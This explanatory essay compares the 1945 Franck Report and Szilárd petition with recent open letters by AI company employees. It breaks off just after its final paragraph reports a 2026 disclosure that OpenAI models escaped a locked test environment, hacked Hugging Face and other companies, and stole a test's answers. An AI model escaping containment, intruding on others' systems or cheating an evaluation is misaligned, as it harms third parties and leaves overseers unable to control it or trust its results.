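# The Franck Report and the Szilárd Petition as Precedents for AI Researchers' Warnings

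## What did the two appeals of 1945 ask for?

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project wrote two secret documents, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in June and July 1945, weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In its report to the Secretary of War, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before considering an attack on Japan, and to make international control of nuclear weapons its main goal. The physicist Leo Szilárd wrote the petition to President Harry Truman, and 69 colleagues signed the final version with him. The petition asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Researchers who warn about artificial intelligence, and people who write about those warnings, now cite both documents as precedents.

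### The wartime setting

Both documents came from the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago. It was one site of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime Army programme under General Leslie Groves that built the first atomic bombs. In December 1942, a team there led by the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. The laboratory also worked out how to make plutonium for bombs.

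Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Szilárd, born in Budapest, was working in Berlin when Hitler took office. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled keeping two packed suitcases in his room until he left for Vienna in the spring of 1933. He later settled in the United States, helped draft the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about a German bomb, and moved to Chicago with Fermi in 1942. He did not oppose using the bomb at first. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short official biography, he wrote to the science administrator Vannevar Bush in January 1944 to urge faster work on it. He reasoned that unless the United States used the bomb in that war, the public would never grasp its power and would not make the sacrifices that peace required.

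By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and the original reason for building the bomb was gone. "It was not clear what we were working for," Szilárd said later. Germany surrendered on 8 May, but Byers (2002) points out in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that this had little effect on the planners, who, according to minutes from May 1943, were already leaning towards a Japanese fleet as the first target. Doubts grew at Chicago partly because people there had time to think. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), Chicago's Met Lab had done its main job and its staff were at some distance from the work elsewhere, while colleagues at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the weapons. The younger Chicago scientists held seminars on the subject despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

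In March, Szilárd wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that the first atomic explosions would probably start a race with Russia, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before it reached him. Truman's office sent Szilárd to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilárd told Byrnes that using the bomb, or even testing it, would reveal that it existed before the government had decided what to do about it after the war. Byrnes replied that Congress would want something to show for two billion dollars. As Szilárd remembered it, Byrnes also thought that Russia "might be more manageable if impressed by American military might". Szilárd had rarely been as depressed as he was when he left Byrnes's house.

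In early May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. The physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, made up its Scientific Panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested at the meeting of 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others rejected the idea because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the shock of a surprise attack would be lost. Byers quotes the committee's notes of 1 June, which record its agreement that the bomb "should be used against Japan as soon as possible". Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reproduces a memorandum of 6 June in which the committee's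 secretary recorded the decision to attack "without prior warning". The target the members had in mind was a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

Compton spoke to the Met Lab's senior staff about the Interim Committee on 2 June, and within days Franck's committee was at work. Accounts differ on why it was formed. According to the Department of Energy, the laboratory's staff wanted a "second opinion" after hearing the Interim Committee's conclusions. Szilárd remembered Compton appointing the group to calm an uproar, because the Army had objected violently to the visit to Byrnes. Byers doubts that Compton passed on the most important conclusion, the advice to use the bomb immediately. Franck's group wrote as though that question were still open, which fits Byers's doubt.

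### The case for a demonstration

The seven members were Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee who ran the laboratory's chemistry division; Donald Hughes; J. J. Nickson, a medical doctor; Eugene Rabinowitch; Glenn Seaborg; J. C. Stearns; and Szilárd. Rabinowitch drafted the report, which is dated 11 June. He later credited Franck and Szilárd with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by disclaiming any authority on national or international policy. The scientists wrote because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. Scientists had often supplied a defence against the weapons they invented, but this time they could promise no efficient one, so protection would have to come from politics.

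The Franck Report then considered how the United States might try to protect itself alone. It argued that secrecy would not last, because the basic facts were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything, French scientists could catch up quickly, and Russian scientists had understood the implications in 1940 and could retrace the American steps "within a few years". The report also doubted that a monopoly on uranium would work. Western powers held the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had old ones, and Russia covered a fifth of the earth's land, so nobody could safely assume it had no large reserves.

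The Franck Report granted that American industry could build more bombs than anyone else, but argued that this would not help much. A rival who expected to lose a long contest would have more reason to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. The only purely national defence the committee could see was to scatter the population and its factories. It estimated that in ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city, and that a country with ten tons of such material could expect to destroy 500 square miles or more. Americans would therefore have to spread out until no set of areas totalling 500 square miles was worth attacking. The committee knew this sounded drastic, and included it to show what the country would face without an agreement.

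The Franck Report also warned that, without an agreement, the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first estimate was close, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

The Franck Report's argument therefore depended on whether an agreement was possible. The report argued that it was, because nuclear war must horrify every government, including Moscow's. "Only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could stand in the way. Apart from the shared fear, the report offered little evidence for this large claim. But if it is right, the way the United States first revealed the bomb mattered a great deal. A surprise attack would shock Russia, neutral countries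 and even allies. They would find it hard to believe that a nation which had secretly built and suddenly released such a weapon, "as indiscriminate as the rocket bomb and a million times more destructive", sincerely wanted to abolish it. Burr cites the historian Martin Sherwin's observation that the Franck committee and Truman's circle both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians. Byrnes hoped to profit from the shock, while the committee thought it would ruin the chance of an agreement.

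The Franck Report weighed this loss against a military gain that it described as doubtful. The first bombs would be few and inefficient, and ordinary bombing would already have burned down most of Japan's major cities. The report also pointed to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled in large quantities but not used. Polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war in the Pacific. The committee considered the special horror of gas partly irrational, but still took this disapproval as a sign that the public, if it knew the facts, might not support being the first to use atomic bombs on civilians.

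The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb "on the desert or a barren island" instead of using it on Japan, with representatives of all the United Nations (at that time, the countries allied against Germany and Japan) watching. America could then say to the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." Lawrence had raised the idea of a demonstration as a way to make Japan surrender, but the Franck committee wanted one chiefly for its effect on other governments and on the chances of a later treaty.

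The Franck Report accepted that the United States could bomb Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. The United States might first give Japan an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a chosen area. Other nations would then share responsibility for the decision.

The Franck Report answered two objections. The first was that scientists who had started the project should not be reluctant to use the bomb. The committee replied that they had built it in a hurry because they feared Germany would build one. The second was Byrnes's point about money. The committee thought the public would understand that a country may prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency, and argued that the plants and materials would be useful in peacetime anyway.

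### How control would work

The committee called its ideas about control preliminary and left the details to statesmen and lawyers. A country that joined would have to give up some sovereignty over parts of its economy.

The simplest method of control was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines and monitor the ore extracted, and each country would receive too little uranium to separate the explosive isotope on a large scale. (Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in weight; only some can sustain the fast chain reaction in a bomb.) Rationing had a major drawback, because it would also rule out nuclear power, but it would leave enough uranium to produce radioactive materials for science, industry and medicine.

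With more trust, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept exact accounts of what happened to each pound of uranium. The committee foresaw two problems. Later plants would repeatedly use the same pound of fissionable material to make more out of thorium, another metal, so inspectors would have to track thorium too. And even with honest accounts, a country could legally stockpile pure material and turn it into bombs as soon as it left the agreement. To address this, the committee passed on a suggestion to "denature" the material by diluting it with other isotopes, so that it could still run a power plant but would need further purification before it could go into a weapon. Developing the process would take two or three years.

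The Franck Report insisted on inspections, stating that "No paper agreement can be sufficient" because no nation could stake its existence on the signatures of others. The parties would have to treat any attempt to obstruct the inspectors as a withdrawal from the agreement. The report did not say what the other countries should do next.

### If control looked unlikely

All of this assumed that an agreement was within reach. The Franck Report also considered what the United States should do if it was not, but short accounts of the report, including the Department of Energy's, tend to leave this out. In that case, the report considered an early attack on Japan "even more doubtful", "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", and said that even an early demonstration might be against American interests.

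The Franck Report argued that if an arms race was coming anyway, the leading country should want it to start late. The first bombs required either a rare form of uranium or an equivalent material made using it, and producing either one took huge, costly plants. The United States was close to a second stage, in which it could convert common uranium and thorium into bomb material, and that stage could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, it was better to let other countries enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing for certain that a bomb would work. A longer lead would also strengthen the American bargaining position in any later negotiation.

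The Franck Report conceded that waiting might be a mistake if Congress and the public would not pay for research without seeing a result. Enough information could leak for other countries to start their own work while American work stalled, and news of a secret programme would increase their distrust.

Szilárd had been thinking along these lines since at least March. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he had asked whether two years of work on better production methods might give the United States an "overwhelming superiority" before it approached Russia about controls. He later thought this delay would have failed. He conceded that Byrnes had a point, because a government forms a policy only under pressure, and a secret bomb would have created no pressure.

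### The first petition and its cover letter

By early July Szilárd no longer believed that anyone could persuade the government not to bomb Japanese cities. He also guessed that a test was near, because the Army had stopped phone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos. He thought the scientists could now only go on record.

The first version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilárd, 1945) is dated 3 July. In it, Szilárd called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He reminded Truman that American planes were by then bombing Japan with methods that Americans had condemned a few years earlier, when Germany used them on English cities. He closed by asking Truman, as Commander-in-Chief, to forbid any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

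Even this version left open the possibility of using the bomb. Earlier in the text, Szilárd wrote that an attack could not be justified, "at least not unless" the United States had announced its terms and given Japan an opportunity to surrender. If Japan still refused, the United States might have to re-examine its position. The request at the end did not include this exception.

Szilard explained his purpose in a letter sent with the petition, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He told his colleagues that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". Arguments from expediency could be made both for and against the bomb, but they required a thorough analysis of the country's position after the war, and a short petition had no room for that. He admitted that the chance of changing anything might be small, but he wanted a large number of scientists to be "clearly and unmistakably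 on record". Many of them, he wrote, blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's acts, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. Those Germans would have risked life and liberty by protesting, while the scientists in Chicago risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

Szilárd's cover letter makes a different kind of argument from the Franck Report, which he had signed three weeks earlier. The Franck Report considered what an attack would do to trust, the arms race and American security. Showing that an attack would help on all three counts would have answered most of the report's case, but not the cover letter's. The two documents also use "expediency" differently. The Franck Report contrasts "military expediency", which it opposes, with "long-range national policy". Szilárd treated both as matters of expediency and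 contrasted them with conscience.

### What the final petition asked for

Some scientists in the laboratory resisted the moral case. Szilárd noticed that the leading physicists and many biologists had signed the petition, but hardly any chemists had. When he asked why, the chemists told him that the only question was whether using the bomb or continuing the war without it would save more lives. Others said they would sign something milder, so he rewrote the petition.

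For the final text of 17 July, also titled *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilárd removed the passages on annihilation and on the bombing of cities and added two paragraphs about the future. He wrote that if rival powers held such weapons without control, every city would be in danger of sudden destruction, and that its lead gave the United States an "obligation of restraint". He argued that breaking this obligation would make it harder to bring the weapons under control later. This is close to the Franck committee's argument about trust, so the label "purely moral" fits the final petition less well than the first.

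The request also changed and now had two parts. The signers asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in this war unless it had published detailed terms for Japan and "Japan knowing these terms has refused to surrender". If Japan did refuse, they asked him to decide himself whether to use the bombs, in light of the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". They accepted that the country might then, in certain circumstances, be forced to use them. About the terms, they said only that they hoped the Japanese could expect a peaceful life in their homeland. They took no position on whether Japan could keep its emperor, which officials in Washington were debating that month.

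The final petition did not oppose all use of the bomb. Burr describes it as "not explicitly rejecting military use". It also did not ask for a demonstration, because the signers disagreed about one, as Szilárd explained in an accompanying letter of 19 July. Some feared that any early showing of the bomb would set off a race with Russia, and wanted none until the government had settled its policy. Others thought that hiding the bomb would breed distrust, and favoured an early demonstration. The Franck Report had set out both options, and the petition recommended neither. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, Szilárd said that a demonstration had never been "the real issue". He thought that ending a war by threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as ending it by violence, and that negotiation would have made both unnecessary.

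Seventy people, including Szilárd, signed the final petition, only eleven more than had signed the 3 July version. They ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner and the head of the biology division to junior chemists, a technician and a woman whose job title was "Computer". About twenty had chemists' titles, so the milder wording seems to have persuaded some chemists to sign. If Szilárd was right that the first list had hardly any chemists, some of the physicists and biologists who signed on 3 July did not sign again. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilárd and Nickson signed the final petition. Franck had told Szilárd that he agreed with it but would sign only if it went to the President through official channels. Szilárd agreed to use those channels, but Franck's name is not on the list.

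## What became of the two appeals?

The Franck Report is dated 56 days before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Szilárd's final petition is dated 20 days before it. Officials rejected the report's main proposal within ten days and never answered the petition.

### The report in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, and Franck left it with an assistant. Compton added a covering memorandum. He complained that the committee had ignored "the probable net saving of many lives" and the argument that, without wartime use, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The complaint about lives was wrong, because the report weighed saving American lives against the loss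 of trust. Compton also told Stimson that the Scientific Panel would report back within days. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect, though Burr notes that Compton urged Stimson to study it.

Compton sat on the Panel himself. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the Panel's answer of 16 June, fills less than two pages. The four physicists wrote that the first use should improve international relations and help save American lives. They acknowledged that some colleagues, who wanted a purely technical demonstration, feared an attack would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others thought immediate military use would save lives and improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel leaned towards the second view. Its members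 could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The Panel gave no reasons for that judgement about a demonstration. It considered only whether a demonstration would end the war, while the Franck committee wanted one mainly to help secure a later treaty. Byers doubts that the Panel was neutral, because Oppenheimer was deeply involved with the group choosing targets and Compton proposed in 1946 that a world police force keep the peace with atomic bombs. Although the Panel had just given advice on political, social and military problems, it ended by disclaiming any "special competence" in them.

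To build trust, the Panel proposed that the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it, and invite their suggestions for cooperation.

The Interim Committee sided with the Panel on 21 June. Ptak (2008) quotes its decision, which reaffirmed the committee's early June advice about timing, surprise and the kind of target. The Panel had proposed consulting other governments, but according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, a chapter from a history of the Manhattan Project, the committee suggested only that Truman mention the new weapon at the July conference of Allied leaders.

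The museum is not certain that Stimson ever saw the report, and Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, finds it unclear how much the administration discussed it. But Burr reproduces a memorandum of 26 June, five days after Stimson's committee had decided, in which his assistant, George Harrison, summarised the report's basic arguments for him.

Vaynman also writes that neither the Panel nor the Interim Committee seriously considered the report's ideas on international control. However, according to *The Manhattan Project*, another account of these meetings, Stimson told Truman on 6 June that the committee's members generally favoured international agreements with a system of inspections. They disagreed with the Chicago scientists about whether a surprise attack would ruin the chance of reaching such an agreement.

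One committee member, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, did change his mind, writing on 27 June that Japan should receive a preliminary warning. According to some accounts, he took the case to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied any such meeting and that White House appointment logs support his denial. Rabinowitch remembered a feeling in Chicago of being "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", because nobody in Washington ever reacted.

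### Would a demonstration have worked?

In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recalled further objections to a demonstration. Byrnes thought nobody would be much impressed by a bomb dropped on a Japanese forest. Another objection was that an explosion on a deserted island would wreck no buildings. Arneson added that the test in New Mexico had left little except some glassy ground. The test, on 16 July, cannot have influenced the decision in June, but it supports the objection in hindsight.

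Byers argues that there was time to try a demonstration, because the Army did not plan to invade Japan until 1 November and a failed demonstration in August would still have left weeks for something else. She also cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before the end of the year, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians still dispute that conclusion. If it is right, the bombings were unnecessary, but it does not show that a demonstration would have worked.

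Events in Tokyo give the Panel some support. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein has argued that the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August triggered a much more decisive response from Japan than the bombing of Hiroshima two days earlier. If so, an explosion on an empty island would probably not have ended the war by itself. This does not weaken the committee's own reason for a demonstration, which was its effect on other governments.

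### How the petition got lost

Szilárd wanted signatures from the other laboratories too. Edward Teller received the petition at Los Alamos and asked Oppenheimer about it. Oppenheimer had already signed the Panel's advice to Stimson. In a later interview, quoted in the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller recalled Oppenheimer saying that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind", and said he was ashamed of having given in. Teller's regret may be partly hindsight, because the historian Martin Sherwin, cited in Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, found evidence that the two men had never disagreed on the matter.

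Eugene Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where people signed it until the Army stopped its circulation. Officers argued the text was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Gest, then a young chemist, signed there. Decades later, he found his name in the National Archives with 66 others, under a different text. Its signers asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction, a request Szilárd's petition did not include.

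Counts of the signatures differ largely because there were several texts. Szilárd's final version has 70 signatures, although his receipt for it, dated 19 July, records "67 scientists". Gest also counted 67. He found another 18 names on a petition of 13 July, and he added these and the Oak Ridge names to his Chicago count to reach a total of about 152. The figure of 88 in some accounts comes from a book about Oak Ridge signatures, and Gest could not confirm it.

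Szilárd gave the final petition to Compton on 19 July, in an envelope sealed for the person authorised to open the President's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district for Groves. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order for the first atomic attack. He recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", because he thought this would help keep politically minded scientists within official channels. Groves kept them for another week. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and Harrison put them in the secret file. When Gest examined the envelope, he found that it had been torn open roughly and bore no official receipt mark.

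Truman was out of the country, but Stimson had returned from Europe on 30 July, as Gest notes. Accounts of the petition's fate, including Gest's, still often cite both men's absence. Arneson recorded other reasons in a memorandum of May 1946: the proper authorities had already settled the question, and the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He described the petition as a request not to use the bomb in the war at all, ignoring the conditions in its final text.

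### One poll, several majorities

Nichols also told Groves that the papers generally supported the existing plans for the bomb. His evidence was a poll that Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to take in Chicago. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) explained that section chiefs showed their group members five options, and each member put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. About two-thirds of the other academic staff then available voted.

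| Option | Votes | Share | Demonstration first? | Full military use allowed? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% | No | Yes |
| 2. Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Demonstration in the US with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% | Yes | No |
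| 5. Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% | No | No |

Options 1 to 3 all allowed full military use in the end and together received 87% of the vote, while options 2 to 4 all began with some kind of demonstration and received 83%. Most voters chose option 2 or 3 and so count in both totals. Nichols added options 1 and 2 and later wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". *U.S. News & World Report* added options 2 and 3 in 1960 and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration first. *Unexpected Opposition*, an online account of the petition, says somebody "manipulated" the figures to reach 87%, but 87% is the sum of options 1 to 3.

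The poll's meaning depends largely on option 2, a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a bomb on an isolated base or on something much closer to a city. Daniels's memorandum does not define it. Even so, the poll only weakly supported Nichols's conclusion. The plan of 21 June included no warning and no pause for surrender before full use, so the closest match was option 1, which got 15%. The poll also gives little support to the memory of the Chicago scientists as opponents of the bomb. Only 19 of the 150 ruled out military use, and 16 of those wanted a demonstration.

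The online transcript of the memorandum dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Ptak places the poll before the New Mexico test of 16 July. Thursday 12 July fits both the weekday and Ptak's account, and a misreading of "12" as "18" would explain the error.

### Reprisals and secrecy

Groves was looking for evidence against Szilárd while the first petition was circulating. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser and once Szilárd's employer at Oxford, to ask what he and Szilárd had discussed in Washington in 1943. As Dannen (1995) explains in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, any leak of secrets could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Groves did not mention the petition in the letter, and he had distrusted Szilárd for years. Cherwell replied that Szilárd's security had been "good to the point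 of brusqueness" and that Szilárd had refused to answer one of his technical questions.

The other signers had less protection. The archive file with Szilárd's petition also holds two undated lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date each person left the project. Dannen, who published the signers' names, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, but the lists do not state their purpose. According to the museum, few signers kept working in the weapons industry. Many could not get security clearance, but others refused such work on moral grounds, so the low number does not show how many were punished.

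Szilárd tried to publish the petition soon after the bombings. Groves had it reclassified as secret, and Szilárd demanded a written reason. An officer replied, in a letter stamped "Secret", that he could not know what Groves was thinking, but supposed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Gest dates the petition's release to September 1958, but stamps on Szilárd's copy show that its classification was cancelled on 23 July 1957.

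The Franck Report came out much sooner, with cuts. Rabinowitch asked for its release in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found a list of eight changes that the Manhattan Project had required. Some concerned thorium, which Groves was secretly trying to buy up. Wellerstein could see no technical purpose for others. The censors removed the statement that how the bomb was first revealed might be of "fateful importance", and the warning that a surprise attack could destroy all chance of an agreement, so the first public readers got a weaker version of the committee's main argument.

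The censors had scratched out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he examined an original in 2014. In it, the committee feared that an early, unannounced attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is unsure of the word "nascent".

### Could either appeal have changed the decision?

Historians disagree about how much of a decision Truman made, and so about how much the appeals could have changed; Burr sets out the main positions. Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz argue that Truman made a real choice among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls Truman's part a decision "not to override previous plans". Gest, who signed the Szilárd Petition hoping to influence the choice of targets, came to agree with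 Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum.

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make until after the attack. Truman's diary from the July conference gives this some support. Truman approved removing Kyoto from the target list and described the targets as "military objectives". Bernstein and others take this as a sign that he did not grasp what the bomb would do, or had deceived himself about it.

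If Wellerstein is right, a document that reached Truman might have mattered more for its facts than for its argument. The final petition contained few facts, because Szilárd had cut the first version's blunt passage on the annihilation of cities.

Wellerstein maintains that nobody ever told Truman that a demonstration was an option. But in memoirs that Gest quotes, Clark Clifford, who later advised Truman, recalled him saying that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after so terrible a war. Clifford was repeating a conversation decades later, and he too wrote that nobody had given Truman a full argument for a demonstration.

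### The scientists' movement and the failure of control

After the war the scientists could speak in public. In September 1945 Chicago veterans of the project founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, whose *Bulletin* Rabinowitch edited until his death in 1973. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported in November that 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT were calling for international control. Szilárd presented the Franck committee's argument about dispersing cities to the Senate. According to the newspaper report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he estimated that relocating American industry and population would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, while Russia would need only two or three years.

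The movement won its domestic campaign. It opposed the May–Johnson bill, which the scientists considered a plan for military control, and backed Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill. The McMahon Act of 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

Stimson became an unexpected ally of the scientists on international control. In September 1945 he sent Truman a memorandum expressing a view of trust close to the Franck committee's. He urged a direct approach to the Soviet Union and warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet suspicion. He raised the idea at his last cabinet meeting, which reached no conclusion.

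The government did produce a plan. A board under David Lilienthal, which included Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, and it became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would itself carry out the dangerous activities, beginning with raw materials and moving on to industrial production. The Franck committee had suggested letting countries run their own plants under inspection, but Acheson's committee, which included Groves, thought that policing national programmes offered little hope of security. The new plan would release secrets in stages, and the United States could go on making bombs until a later stage, which the report did not specify.

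Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and the talks failed. Arneson, who joined the American delegation, remembered being thrilled by the original plan, but said that within months it was clear the Russians would not accept it. He thought this vindicated Byrnes. The failure is also consistent with the Franck committee's prediction that a surprise attack would make an agreement harder to reach. It doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded if the United States had only demonstrated the bomb.

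The Franck Report's forecast about timing is easier to check. The Soviet test of August 1949 came four years and about six weeks after the New Mexico test, slightly later than the report's "three or four years". The Interim Committee's estimate of the American lead, three to ten years, was wider but not very different. Officials grew more confident after the war. In March 1946 Acheson's committee expressed "serious doubt" that any country other than Britain or Canada could manage a five-year programme.

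## How do AI researchers' letters and warnings invoke them?

The best-known letters by AI company employees, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), do not mention the Franck Report, the Szilárd petition or anyone who signed them. A few signers of the 2026 statement separately compared AI to the atomic bomb, but they were referring to the bomb's physics or the race to build it. Most explicit references to Szilárd and Franck come from commentators.

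Warnings about AI made nuclear comparisons before these letters appeared. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". TIME reported that the signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement used nuclear war to show how serious the danger was and did not mention the scientists of 1945.

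### A Right to Warn

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn* in June 2024. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed it.

The signers addressed the companies rather than a government. They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments. Employees could have shared it, but broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Whistleblower law was little help because it mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

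The signers asked companies for four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding benefits they had already earned. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would also not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Similarly, in 1945 Franck would sign Szilárd's petition only if it went through official channels.

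According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already backed away from a policy that threatened to take stock options from departing employees who did not cooperate. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Some readers had hoped to learn more about the dangers themselves. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, called it "baffling" that the signers worried about a piece of paper instead of warning people about real harms. He thought they should speak up and accept the consequences. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also remarked on how few details they gave. The signers did cover the risks in only one sentence, from inequality and misinformation to human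 extinction, and they reported no specific event inside any company. But their complaint was that they were not free to report such things.

### We Will Not Be Divided

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, in which they asked their own companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

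The letter also let the signers find out about each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their accusation that the Pentagon was dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", a strategy they said works only if "none of us know where the others stand". The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified the signatures but let people sign anonymously. By an early count, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand. The Decoder reported a separate letter in which more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on Google's Gemini models.

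Google continued negotiating with the Pentagon after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In April, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, Google was by then reportedly close to a deal with the Pentagon.

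Of the insider letters, this one is closest in subject to the 1945 appeals because it concerns what a government may do with a new technology in war, but none of the passages quoted in these news reports refers to the atomic scientists. The signers could ask a private company to decline to supply the Pentagon, an option the Chicago scientists lacked because the Army itself ran the bomb project.

### Pacing the Frontier

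On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked other companies. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole the answers to a test they were taking. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*.

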